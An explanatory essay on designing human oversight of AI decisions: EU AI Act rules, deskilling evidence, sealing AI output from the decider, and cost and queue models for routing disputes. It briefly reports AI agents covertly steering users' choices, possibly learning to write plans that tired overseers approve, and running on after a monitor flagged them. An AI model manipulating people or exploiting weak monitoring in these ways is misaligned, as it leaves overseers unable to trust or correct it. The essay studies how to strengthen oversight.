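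He also criticises the idea that frequent overrides make an algorithm safe. If officials don't trust its accuracy, or it omits something essential, they should fix the problem or stop using it. In the invented town, if the council knew that neither forecasting system allowed for gaps in the barrier, it could have asked the suppliers to fix this years ago. Relying on the engineer to compensate every time would let the suppliers avoid the work.

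Some of this goes too far. A forecasting system can be very good on most nights and poor on a few that the town can identify, and scrapping it would then throw away good forecasts. People can also correct machines in some settings. In the English breast-screening trial, human arbiters rejected most of the AI's mistaken recalls, although they also missed some cancers. Green himself accepts that better designs could improve human oversight, and he leaves open how much.

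Green's objection also applies differently to unaided decisions. A common requirement for meaningful oversight is that people consider all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm. Green thinks this is difficult or impossible in practice, because the algorithm's output influences people even when they try to resist it. An engineer who hasn't seen the output can't rely on it. But a town could still use the engineer as an excuse for buying two poor systems, by promising that a human will decide whenever the systems disagree.

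Green proposes institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. The same test would suit human-only decisions. The town should have to publish how often its engineers are right when the systems disagree, just as it should publish the systems' records.

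### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the design of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. It isn't clear that a flood forecasting system is high-risk, but if it is, the people overseeing it must be able to override its output, leave that output out of a decision, and stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure. The text on the European Commission's website requires the supplier to provide these powers "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

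Article 14's right to override an AI system doesn't oblige anyone to decide without one. The manager could read both forecasts every night, never override either, and still comply. If the town wants certain decisions made without AI advice, it has to require that in its own plan. Somebody must still watch the systems for faults, so the engineer who decides without them can't also be their only overseer. The manager can monitor the forecasts while the engineer works without them.

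Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from their faces on camera. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This isn't a human-only path either, because they are checking a match the system has already made, and both may defer to it. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

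Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think using a system as instructed presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Police may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on a biometric match from recorded images. None of these duties requires the overseer to work without the system's output.

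Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities companies need for compliance weren't ready. Only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The table shows the position in December 2026.

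| Rules | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | 25 May 2018 | Already applies |

Most high-risk systems already in use when the new rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Other parts of the AI Act already apply, including its bans on certain practices and a weakened duty to support staff's understanding of AI.

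Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions about individuals that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires the decision. In both cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

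Article 22 wouldn't cover a forecast based on river gauges, because it doesn't use personal data. It might well cover a system that used medical records to decide which care home residents got seats on the first bus. If a nurse read the system's ranking and made the decision, it would no longer be solely automated, as long as her involvement was real. Green notes that under official guidance, a decision counts as solely automated if people accept a system's output too often. This test is awkward because people ought to accept the output often if the system is usually right. A nurse who ranked the residents without seeing the system's ranking would clearly have made her own decision, even if the two matched.

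The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier under Article 22. An early draft of the position of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

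### Does fear of blame make people defer?

People may defer to AI advice because they fear blame, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Doctors may go along with the advice because they fear malpractice suits, and the bail judges in Albright's study may have followed lenient recommendations because these protected them from blame. Neither example shows how much people defer because they fear blame and how much because they trust the advice.

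Making people feel responsible could instead lead them to check more carefully. Some older flight-simulator studies found this, but Kupfer and colleagues' recruitment experiment did not. The effect may depend on what people expect to be blamed for. Someone who expects criticism for any bad outcome has a reason to check the machine, while someone who expects criticism only for overriding it has a reason to follow its advice. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same cases and varying only which decisions a review panel would examine.

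When two systems disagree, following one protects the manager less from blame, because critics can point to the other. She may then look for the decision that is easiest to defend. The town's threshold for evacuating is a 20% chance of flooding. But if she expects ten times as much blame for failing to evacuate before a flood as for evacuating unnecessarily, she best protects herself by evacuating whenever the chance is above about 9%, the point where ten times the chance of a flood equals the chance of no flood. At a 15% chance, she would order an evacuation even though the risk is below the town's threshold.

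Hiding the forecasts wouldn't remove that incentive, because the engineer could face the same blame. The council would help more by setting the threshold in advance and promising to judge his decision by what he knew at the time. He would still answer for a careless inspection, but not for bad luck.

### What the record must contain

The council can keep that promise only if someone records what the engineer knew. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that organisations often present an org chart as proof of human oversight. It says the evidence should instead include a named reviewer, their authority to decide, when they should intervene, how to escalate a case, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

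An unaided decision needs a more specific record, because someone may later have to show that it really was unaided. In the town, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who decided | The duty engineer, under the authority of the flood plan, after the manager handed over the case at 20:00 |
| What he had seen | Gauge readings, rainfall radar, the gap in the barrier and the number of buses |
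| What he knew about the AI advice | He guessed that the systems disagreed, but had seen neither forecast nor recommendation |
| Decision and reasons | At 22:10, evacuate, because the gap put the chance of a flood at 30%, above the 20% threshold |
| When the AI output was unsealed | Shown to him at 22:35, after the order went out at 22:30 |

The engineer should write down his reasons before he sees the forecasts or learns what the river did, because either could change how he remembers them. Written reasons may leave out some of what influenced him, but he can't adjust them to fit the outcome.

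The time of unsealing shows whether the AI advice could have affected the decision. An automatic access log is better evidence than the engineer's memory, but it won't record everything. If a colleague tells him at nine that system A recommends evacuation, the record should mention the conversation, and the town should count the decision as AI-assisted. If he changes his mind after the unsealing, the record should include both decisions and the reasons for the change.

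The town must also keep what the systems produced. Article 26 will require organisations to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. An inquiry into a flood could easily start later than that, so the town should keep them longer. The logs may show that system B gave a 10% chance at seven o'clock, but they won't necessarily show who read it. The town therefore needs to keep the engineer's record together with the systems' logs, and the clocks used for both must be synchronised.

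## Will people still be able to decide unaided?

A record can show that the duty engineer decided without seeing the forecasts, but not that he still knew how to decide without them. Suppose the town has ten wet nights a year, and he used to judge all ten. If two forecasting systems disagree on 18% of nights, as in the earlier example, and he decides only those, he now judges fewer than two a year. If the suppliers raise both systems' accuracy to 95%, he judges about one. By contrast, the radiologists who read X-rays better without uncertain AI advice had regular practice because reading X-rays was their job.

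### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants and cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a beginner again. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because something has already gone wrong.

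Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which a classroom course can't replace. They also need to know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer who gets a call at eight in the evening lacks that feel because they haven't watched the river rise all afternoon.

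Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never have run the plant by hand, as the first people to supervise its automation had. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Some of this concerns physical control, such as adjusting a valve without overshooting, which is a different skill from judging a flood. She also argues her case without measuring how fast judgement declines.

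### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement comes from bowel examinations. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The AI ran only on some days, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

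Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without the AI, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI, the rate was 25.3%, so the doctors did no better with it than they had done alone a few months earlier. If the fall is real, trials that compare doctors' work with and without AI after they have got used to it will exaggerate its benefit.

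But other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The study therefore covers 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under and over 60 and had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, hardly changed. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called the work "hypothesis-generating".

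Lack of practice is also a poor explanation for the result. Nearly half of the examinations in the second period took place without AI, and three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose their ability to recognize polyps. If the fall is real, the doctors more likely got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

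A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows both studies, but only changes along a row are comparable, because the Polish figures count patients with an adenoma and the Norwegian ones count patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm.

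| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is still consistent with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, while the Polish study estimated a fall of nearly a third. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

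Both results can be right. The Norwegian doctors had given up the AI entirely, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the AI. That would not help the town much, because its human-only path resembles the Polish arrangement. The forecasting systems stay in use, and the engineer has to work without them on particular nights.

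Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, linked such training to better quality measures in trainees' later work. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. However, doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

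In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply be reallocating their skills. If a machine reliably spots polyps, doctors can pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do next. They consider the change unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the machine is off or wrong. Their argument is reasonable in principle, but the Polish study didn't measure those other tasks, so it can't show that doctors put their attention to good use.

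### The handover on Air France 447

The crash of Air France 447 shows how badly a handover can go when disagreeing instruments trigger it. On the night of 31 May 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling.

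The readings recovered within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data the warning relied on. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned, as if he had done the wrong thing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

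French investigators found that the cockpit had displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. Both copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous six months, but neither had any high-altitude training in handling it or in flying by hand. So they had probably never acquired the skill they needed, which is what Bainbridge feared for later generations of operators. The investigators also noted that other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed.

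The automation had flown the routine part of the cruise and handed over to the pilots when its own instruments failed. The town's trigger similarly leaves the engineer with the nights when the evidence is confusing, and he no longer gets to practise on the ordinary ones. He does have hours to decide, whereas the pilots had about a minute. Other crews also lost their airspeed readings and landed safely, so one crash can't show how often such handovers fail.

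### When an AI system should stay silent

An AI system could instead hold back some of its help. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model when a system should stay silent so that people keep listening to it. At each step, a person faces a familiar or an unfamiliar task, and the system either advises her or doesn't. If it does, she follows the advice with probability θ, her engagement. Advice she didn't need lowers θ to θ(1 − η), where η sets how fast her engagement changes. If the advice saves her from a mistake, or she makes one without it, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.

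If η is 0.3 and she starts fully engaged, then after three pieces of advice she didn't need, she follows the next with probability 0.7³, or 34%. If that next task is unfamiliar and she would get it right only 30% of the time alone, her chance of success is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3, or about 54%. If she were still fully engaged, it would be 100%, because advice in the model is always right.

In a simulation that alternated between 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar tasks, people were right 91% of the time when the system advised selectively, 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did. The best policy was to give no advice on familiar tasks, but this depended on people getting almost all of those tasks right. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered that accuracy to 80%, the best policy was to advise every time.

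The model has no variable for skill, so a person who never practises stays as good as before. It also assumes that she can tell what she would have decided without the advice. Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people. The main danger in the model is that people start to ignore the machine's advice, whereas the Polish study suggests that they may rely on it too much. Withholding advice on easy tasks also gives people practice where they need it least. To prepare the engineer for the nights when the systems disagree, the town would have to withhold the forecasts on some difficult nights too.

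### People who spend their days approving

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, may weaken people's judgement in another way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more text and actions than anyone can read and keeps asking for permission to continue. The person overseeing it gets tired of checking and starts to approve quickly. She also does less of the work herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot mistakes.

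The agents may then get worse as well. If developers train them using approvals as a sign of success, the agents can learn to write plans that a tired person will accept, with confident summaries and little detail. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop but have not measured it. Much of their other evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts.

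One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. This explains why the work is tiring, but rest only relieves tiredness and doesn't restore lost knowledge. The Norwegian colonoscopy results give some reason to hope that people recover.

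An emergency manager who has spent the year approving what the systems propose is probably a poor choice to decide unaided for the town, even on a night when she hasn't seen the forecasts.

### What it takes to stay in practice

Regular unaided work is the most popular remedy. Cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggest requiring a certain amount of it, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate fell on those days. Either such days aren't enough, or something else caused the fall. A trial that gave doctors different numbers of AI-free days could help settle this.

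Having doctors work without AI to keep up their skills may harm patients. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital got the same gain, every 100 examinations it did without AI for practice would leave about 14 more patients with no adenoma found.

Forecasting is easier to practise safely, because the engineer can write down his own judgement while the systems' answer takes effect. Based on the earlier timings, he needs about 110 minutes to drive, inspect the levee, read the gauges and reach a decision. Doing this on the eight or so nights a year when the systems agree would take about 15 hours. He should predict the river's peak level as well as whether it will top the levee, because he can check the peak prediction every time.

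If practice kept him right on 70% of disputed nights instead of 50%, he would make one more correct decision about every three years. That seems well worth 15 hours a year when 900 homes are at stake, although nobody has measured how much the practice would help.

Drills can cover situations that are too rare or dangerous for ordinary work. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator was good enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions needed an expensive, realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. The Air France copilots' exercise shows that a drill in one setting may not prepare people for another. The town's exercises on past floods could include a stuck gauge or a closed road, and would take a few evenings.

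Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an AI system's output to see whether people catch them. Anyone who misses too many would get a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting the errors only in exercises would avoid most of that problem and some of the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues worry about. But people would be more alert during an exercise than on a normal day, so the results would overstate how well they usually catch errors.

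A reserve of trained staff protects the town if its engineer is ill, retires or can't get through the water. Reserves cost salaries or on-call pay, and they leave each engineer with less experience. If two engineers share two disputed nights a year, each gets only one, so a second engineer needs practice nights of his own. Sharing an engineer with other towns would give him experience with more rivers, but a regional storm could leave several towns needing him at once.

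A 2026 proposal for chemical plants goes further and would require managers to show that staff could run the plant for 72 hours without AI and within agreed error limits. Managers would record how long people took to regain safe control, how many mistakes they made and what share of staff had taken part in drills. After a failure, the AI would return only as an adviser at first, while people kept running the plant.

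This is a better standard than a manual's promise of human control, but it is untested. Its example is an invented exercise in which a junior operator realises he has never run the equipment with the AI off. A demonstration before the AI takes over would also be misleading on its own, because staff who ran the plant by hand last month should pass easily. Managers would have to repeat it, especially once those people had left. Even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

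No organisation has the time and money to maintain every skill, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls for a discussion about which human abilities deserve them. If the town decides not to maintain its engineer's unaided judgement, it should take him out of the plan and use the council's rule to settle the disagreement, because otherwise it will be relying on someone who may not have made a flood forecast in over a year.

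## How should the procedure be written and tested?

Keeping an engineer in practice makes sense only if the town gives him cases that he decides better than the alternatives would. An organisation can find those cases by comparing what each route costs on average:

expected cost = (error rate × loss per error) + staff cost + (cost of an hour's delay × hours taken).

The best route is the one with the lowest total.

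### Comparing the routes

The town has had too few floods to fill in this formula, so this example uses an invented bank. Two AI systems screen its large payments for fraud, and sometimes one recommends blocking a payment while the other recommends releasing it. The bank can then follow the system with the better record, have an analyst decide after seeing both recommendations, or have an analyst decide without seeing them, by phoning the customer and reading the account history. A wrong decision costs $100,000 on average. The table shows how each option performed in past disagreements.

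| Route | Error rate in disputes | Staff cost | Hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI system | 45% | $0 | 0 |
| Assisted analyst | 38% | $200 | 0.5 |
| Unaided analyst | 33% | $400 | 1 |

If an hour's delay costs D dollars, a dispute costs $45,000 with the AI system, $38,200 + 0.5D with the assisted analyst and $33,400 + D with the unaided one. The unaided analyst is cheapest when D is below $9,600, the assisted analyst is cheapest between $9,600 and $13,600, and following the AI system is cheapest above $13,600. Delaying a routine invoice costs almost nothing, while a customer about to miss out on a property purchase might lose $12,000 an hour, so the bank could sensibly use different routes for different payments.

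The error rates must come from disputed cases. Suppose that across all payments the AI system is wrong 8% of the time, assisted analysts 6% and unaided analysts 10%. If D is $5,000, those rates make the AI system look cheapest, at $8,000 a case, and the unaided analyst most expensive, at $15,400. In disputed cases, however, the unaided analyst costs less than the AI system, at $38,400 compared with $45,000.

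When some mistakes cost much more than others, the bank should also multiply the rate of each kind of error by its loss and add the results. For example, if releasing a fraudulent payment costs $180,000 and blocking a genuine one costs $20,000, two analysts who are both wrong in 33% of disputes can lose very different amounts. One who wrongly blocks 30% and wrongly releases 3% loses an average of $11,400 per dispute, while one who wrongly blocks 13% and wrongly releases 20% loses $38,600.

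Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, found a similar pattern when they simulated checking many items with AI, people or both. The cheapest plan was nearly all human when people's time was cheap and nearly all AI when it was expensive. When the price of people's time was in between, a mixture cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. But they assume that human reviewers are always right. They also test whether the share of good items in a whole population is high enough, and it is easier to save money on that than on a single dispute.

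In the town, waiting does little harm until one in the morning, when the evacuation order has to go out. After that, people may die because of the delay. The town can therefore rule out any route to a decision that would miss the deadline, and compare the rest on errors and staff costs.

### A sample procedure

The town's plan could look like this:

1. Detect the disagreement. At eight o'clock, software compares the two forecasts. If only one is above the 20% threshold for evacuating, the software pages the emergency manager and the duty engineer without displaying either forecast.
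2. Check the time. The engineer needs 210 minutes, including a margin for one mistake. If he has less, the manager takes a holding action that buys enough time or goes straight to step 8.
3. Check for joint failure. The manager opens both outputs and looks for impossible plans, faulty shared inputs and facts that neither system had. If correcting an input puts both forecasts on the same side of 20%, the dispute is over.
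4. Seal the AI output. The software locks the forecasts, the recommended plans and any messages that quote them, and it logs everyone who opens them.
5. Name the decider. The duty engineer decides. If he has seen either forecast or doesn't answer within 15 minutes, his deputy decides.
6. Decide and record reasons. By midnight, the engineer writes down his decision, his estimate of the chance of a flood and the evidence behind it. The manager then carries out the decision.
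7. Unseal and compare. Once the decision has taken effect, the engineer reads both outputs. He may reopen the case if they contain a fact that he lacked, and the town records any new decision as AI-assisted.
8. Take the default action if time runs out. If the engineer hasn't decided by midnight, the manager orders an evacuation if the average of the two forecasts is above 20%.

Someone has to read the AI output at step 3. The manager does this, so she can't make the decision herself. If the town has only one qualified person awake, software could do some of her work, such as counting buses and detecting a gauge that hasn't moved since noon.

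The council needs to approve step 8 in advance.

### What to seal

Sealing means keeping the AI output from the decider, and from anyone advising him, until his decision is on record. The Spanish experiments on judging guilt suggest that hiding a recommendation he has already read is not enough.

The seal has to cover probabilities and confidence scores as well as recommendations. It should also cover AI-written summaries of the evidence, because they may leave out whatever didn't fit the system's conclusion. Gauge readings, maps and inspection reports stay open. The manager can pass on what she found at step 3 as facts, such as "the upstream gauge is stuck", but she shouldn't add that the correction would raise system B's forecast.

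Showing both recommendations can confuse or frustrate people, though it might seem fairer than showing one. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one participant called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Only six of the 158 people who left comments described this kind of confusion or discomfort, so it may not be common, but it is still worth sparing a tired engineer who has to decide at ten at night.

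### Published designs

The design most like the town's comes from accounting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes an interface that hides the AI panel until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. A software check rejects any record in which the AI's advice came before the estimate. The accountant then reads the AI's conclusion, checks its sources, notes where it differs from the estimate and signs a final decision.

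That final decision is AI-assisted, whereas the town's procedure is to act on the initial estimate. Huang and colleagues have not tested whether recording an estimate first improves accountants' judgement, and they warn that a wrong first estimate can itself become an anchor. The trial they propose wouldn't settle whether recording an estimate first helps, because every participant who saw the AI's advice would do so.

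*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies a similar rule to software security. For serious actions that are hard to undo, a person forms a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. If there is too little time for a competent review, the machine may act only within limits that a named person set beforehand. Steps 2 and 8 follow the same logic, with the council setting the limits.

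*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that debate a business decision and ask for human judgement in listed situations, such as conflicts between firm constraints, trade-offs between values, near ties where a small change would alter the result, and unresolved conflicts between sources. This list is better than a trigger based only on the size of a disagreement, because it covers cases where the agents agree on the facts but someone still has to choose between values. It has no entry for a deadline, so the town would have to add one.

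The final packet from BoardroomAI contains the agents' recommendation, the alternatives, the remaining objections and the conditions for reopening the case, so a person who decides from it is deciding with AI assistance. There is also little evidence that the design works. In a pilot with 12 invented cases, a program supplied the human interventions, and the system reached a valid decision in six cases and declined to decide in the other six.

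The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an AI agent ask a person a question with a set of possible answers and a default that applies if no reply comes in time. This is useful for a customer-service agent that doesn't know which of two orders to cancel. In an evacuation, the council should choose the default, because an AI system that chose its own could decide the outcome whenever the engineer was slow to reply.

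### Why a suggested next step defeats the purpose

A hand-over package is the information a person receives when an AI system passes them a case. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends five items: the original task, a summary of progress, the reason for handing over, a saved copy of the system's state, and the system's suggested next steps. Roitman wants these next steps clearly labelled as suggestions, not decisions.

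This package is sensible for AI-assisted work, but the last item makes it unsuitable for an unaided decision. If the question is whether to evacuate, "suggested next step: keep residents at home" simply repeats system B's recommendation. Because it is labeled a suggestion, the engineer knows he is free to disagree, but it can still influence how he reads the gauges.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this kind of influence on 290 people by comparing a tool that gave recommendations with one that helped people work through hypotheses. People were equally accurate with both, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence to decide and made a different mix of mistakes. Experts were as susceptible as novices. A town that checked only its engineers' overall accuracy would therefore not detect the effect, even if the engineers missed more floods and raised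 fewer false alarms.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial where in 86% of cases people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. It doesn't report how often they would have chosen that option anyway, so the agent may have caused only some of those choices.

The other items need editing too. A progress summary may reveal which plan the system was pursuing, and the reason for handing over may include the system's confidence. The town could divide the package into an open part, with the question, the deadline, the raw evidence and the hard constraints, and a sealed part with everything else.

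Commercial products usually pass on more than this. Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce can give a human representative the whole conversation between the customer and the AI agent, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, according to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026). None of the three examples includes a check that the representative understood the case. The town could add a simple check by having the engineer repeat the deadline, the number of people at risk and the roads that flood first.

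### Testing it on past and live disputes

The cheapest test is to replay old disputes whose outcomes the bank knows. The bank gives the files to analysts who never worked on those cases, and removes the AI output from some copies so that the same dispute can go to one analyst with the AI's advice and to another without it. But an old file contains only what somebody wrote down. An unaided analyst can't phone the customer in a replay, and an engineer can't inspect a barrier as it was last year, so replays may understate how well people do when they can look for new evidence.

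Live tests avoid that problem. For each new dispute, software can randomly choose whether the analyst sees the AI's advice. If analysts chose for themselves, they might ask for help with the hardest cases and make the advice look worse than it is. The bank should randomise only where it has no good reason to prefer showing or withholding the advice, which excludes payments where an hour's delay would be ruinous.

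Ben-Michael and colleagues used this kind of random assignment in their bail trial. The method lets a court learn which group made fewer errors, even though nobody can see how detained people would have behaved if released. A lender that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid could use it too.

Suppose each group contains 100 defendants, of whom an unknown number G would behave well if released. Judges without the AI's advice release 70, of whom 58 behave well and 12 don't. They wrongly detain G − 58 people and wrongly release 12, which makes G − 46 errors. Judges with the advice release 75, of whom 62 behave well and 13 don't, which makes G − 49 errors. Random assignment makes G about the same in both groups, so the advice prevents three errors whatever G is. With real groups this small, a difference of three could easily be chance.

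The bank would need about 1,440 disputes on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 33% and 38%. If it screens 50 large payments a day and the systems disagree on 18% of them, collecting enough disputes for both routes would take 320 working days. The town would need more than a thousand years, so it has to rely on replays, exercises and results from other rivers, and should state in its plan that the error rates are estimates.

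Planted cases, which look real but have a known answer, give faster feedback. Pistillo and colleagues cite two American precedents: airport security staff see fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results they don't know. The bank could plant disputes among its real ones and measure how often unaided analysts get them right. It could also give assisted analysts a wrong recommendation and count how many reject it. As in drills, people may do better than usual if they suspect a test.

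The bank should also test whether the systems' advice stays hidden from analysts. After an unaided decision, it can ask the analyst which system recommended blocking the payment. If analysts guess correctly much more than half the time, the advice may be leaking, or they may have learned which system is stricter.

### Speed and queues

Average decision time may not show where the delay occurs. Pistillo and colleagues report that when one of OpenAI's AI agents misbehaved, a monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The bank should therefore time each stage separately, from the disagreement to the page, from the page to the start of the review, and from the start of the review to the action.

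Queues can change which route is best. Suppose one unaided analyst receives six disputes in an eight-hour day and each takes an hour. The analyst is busy three-quarters of the time, but if disputes arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of three hours, so each dispute takes four hours in all. An assisted analyst who needs half an hour per dispute would take 0.8 hours, including the wait. The unaided route then costs $33,400 + 4D and the assisted route $38,200 + 0.8D. The unaided route is now best only when D is below $1,500, compared with $9,600 when waiting time is ignored.

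A sudden surge of flags is worse. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that at the roughly 50 reviews a week Anthropic reports, 5,000 flags from one incident would take years to clear, although the company could presumably add staff in an emergency. A procedure should set the queue length at which disputes are handled another way. Ghanem predicts, but has not tested, that when there are too many cases, people catch more errors by auditing a sample of reversible actions than by approving every one.

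Changing an AI system can also change how many cases people must review, even when its accuracy barely changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one and 29.6% with the other.

In an experiment mentioned in the same paper, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. So asking analysts how well the procedure is working can't replace counting their errors.

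### Setting the trigger

A trigger is too low if it sends people disputes that the AI system would settle better or more cheaply, and too high if it leaves the AI system with disputes that people should decide. The number of hand-overs alone isn't enough to tell whether a trigger is too low or too high. Roitman suggests that too few hand-overs are a sign of an overconfident AI agent and too many are a sign of badly divided work, but a high rate may just mean that the cases are hard.

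The bank can do better by sorting past disputes by the gap between the two systems' fraud probabilities. Leave the assisted route aside, and suppose the results look like this:

| Gap | Share of disputes | AI system's error rate | Unaided analyst's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 points | 20% | 38% | 40% |
| 20 to 40 points | 35% | 44% | 34% |
| Over 40 points | 45% | 49% | 29% |

An unaided decision is worth its cost if it reduces the error rate by more than (staff cost + delay cost) ÷ loss per error. If an hour's delay costs $2,000, the required reduction is $2,400 ÷ $100,000, or 2.4 percentage points. The analyst achieves this when the gap is over 20 points. A trigger of 10 points would waste $4,400 on every dispute in the top row, and a trigger of 40 would lose $7,600 on every dispute in the middle row. If an hour's delay cost $12,000, the analyst would have to reduce errors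 by 12.4 points, and the right trigger would be 40.

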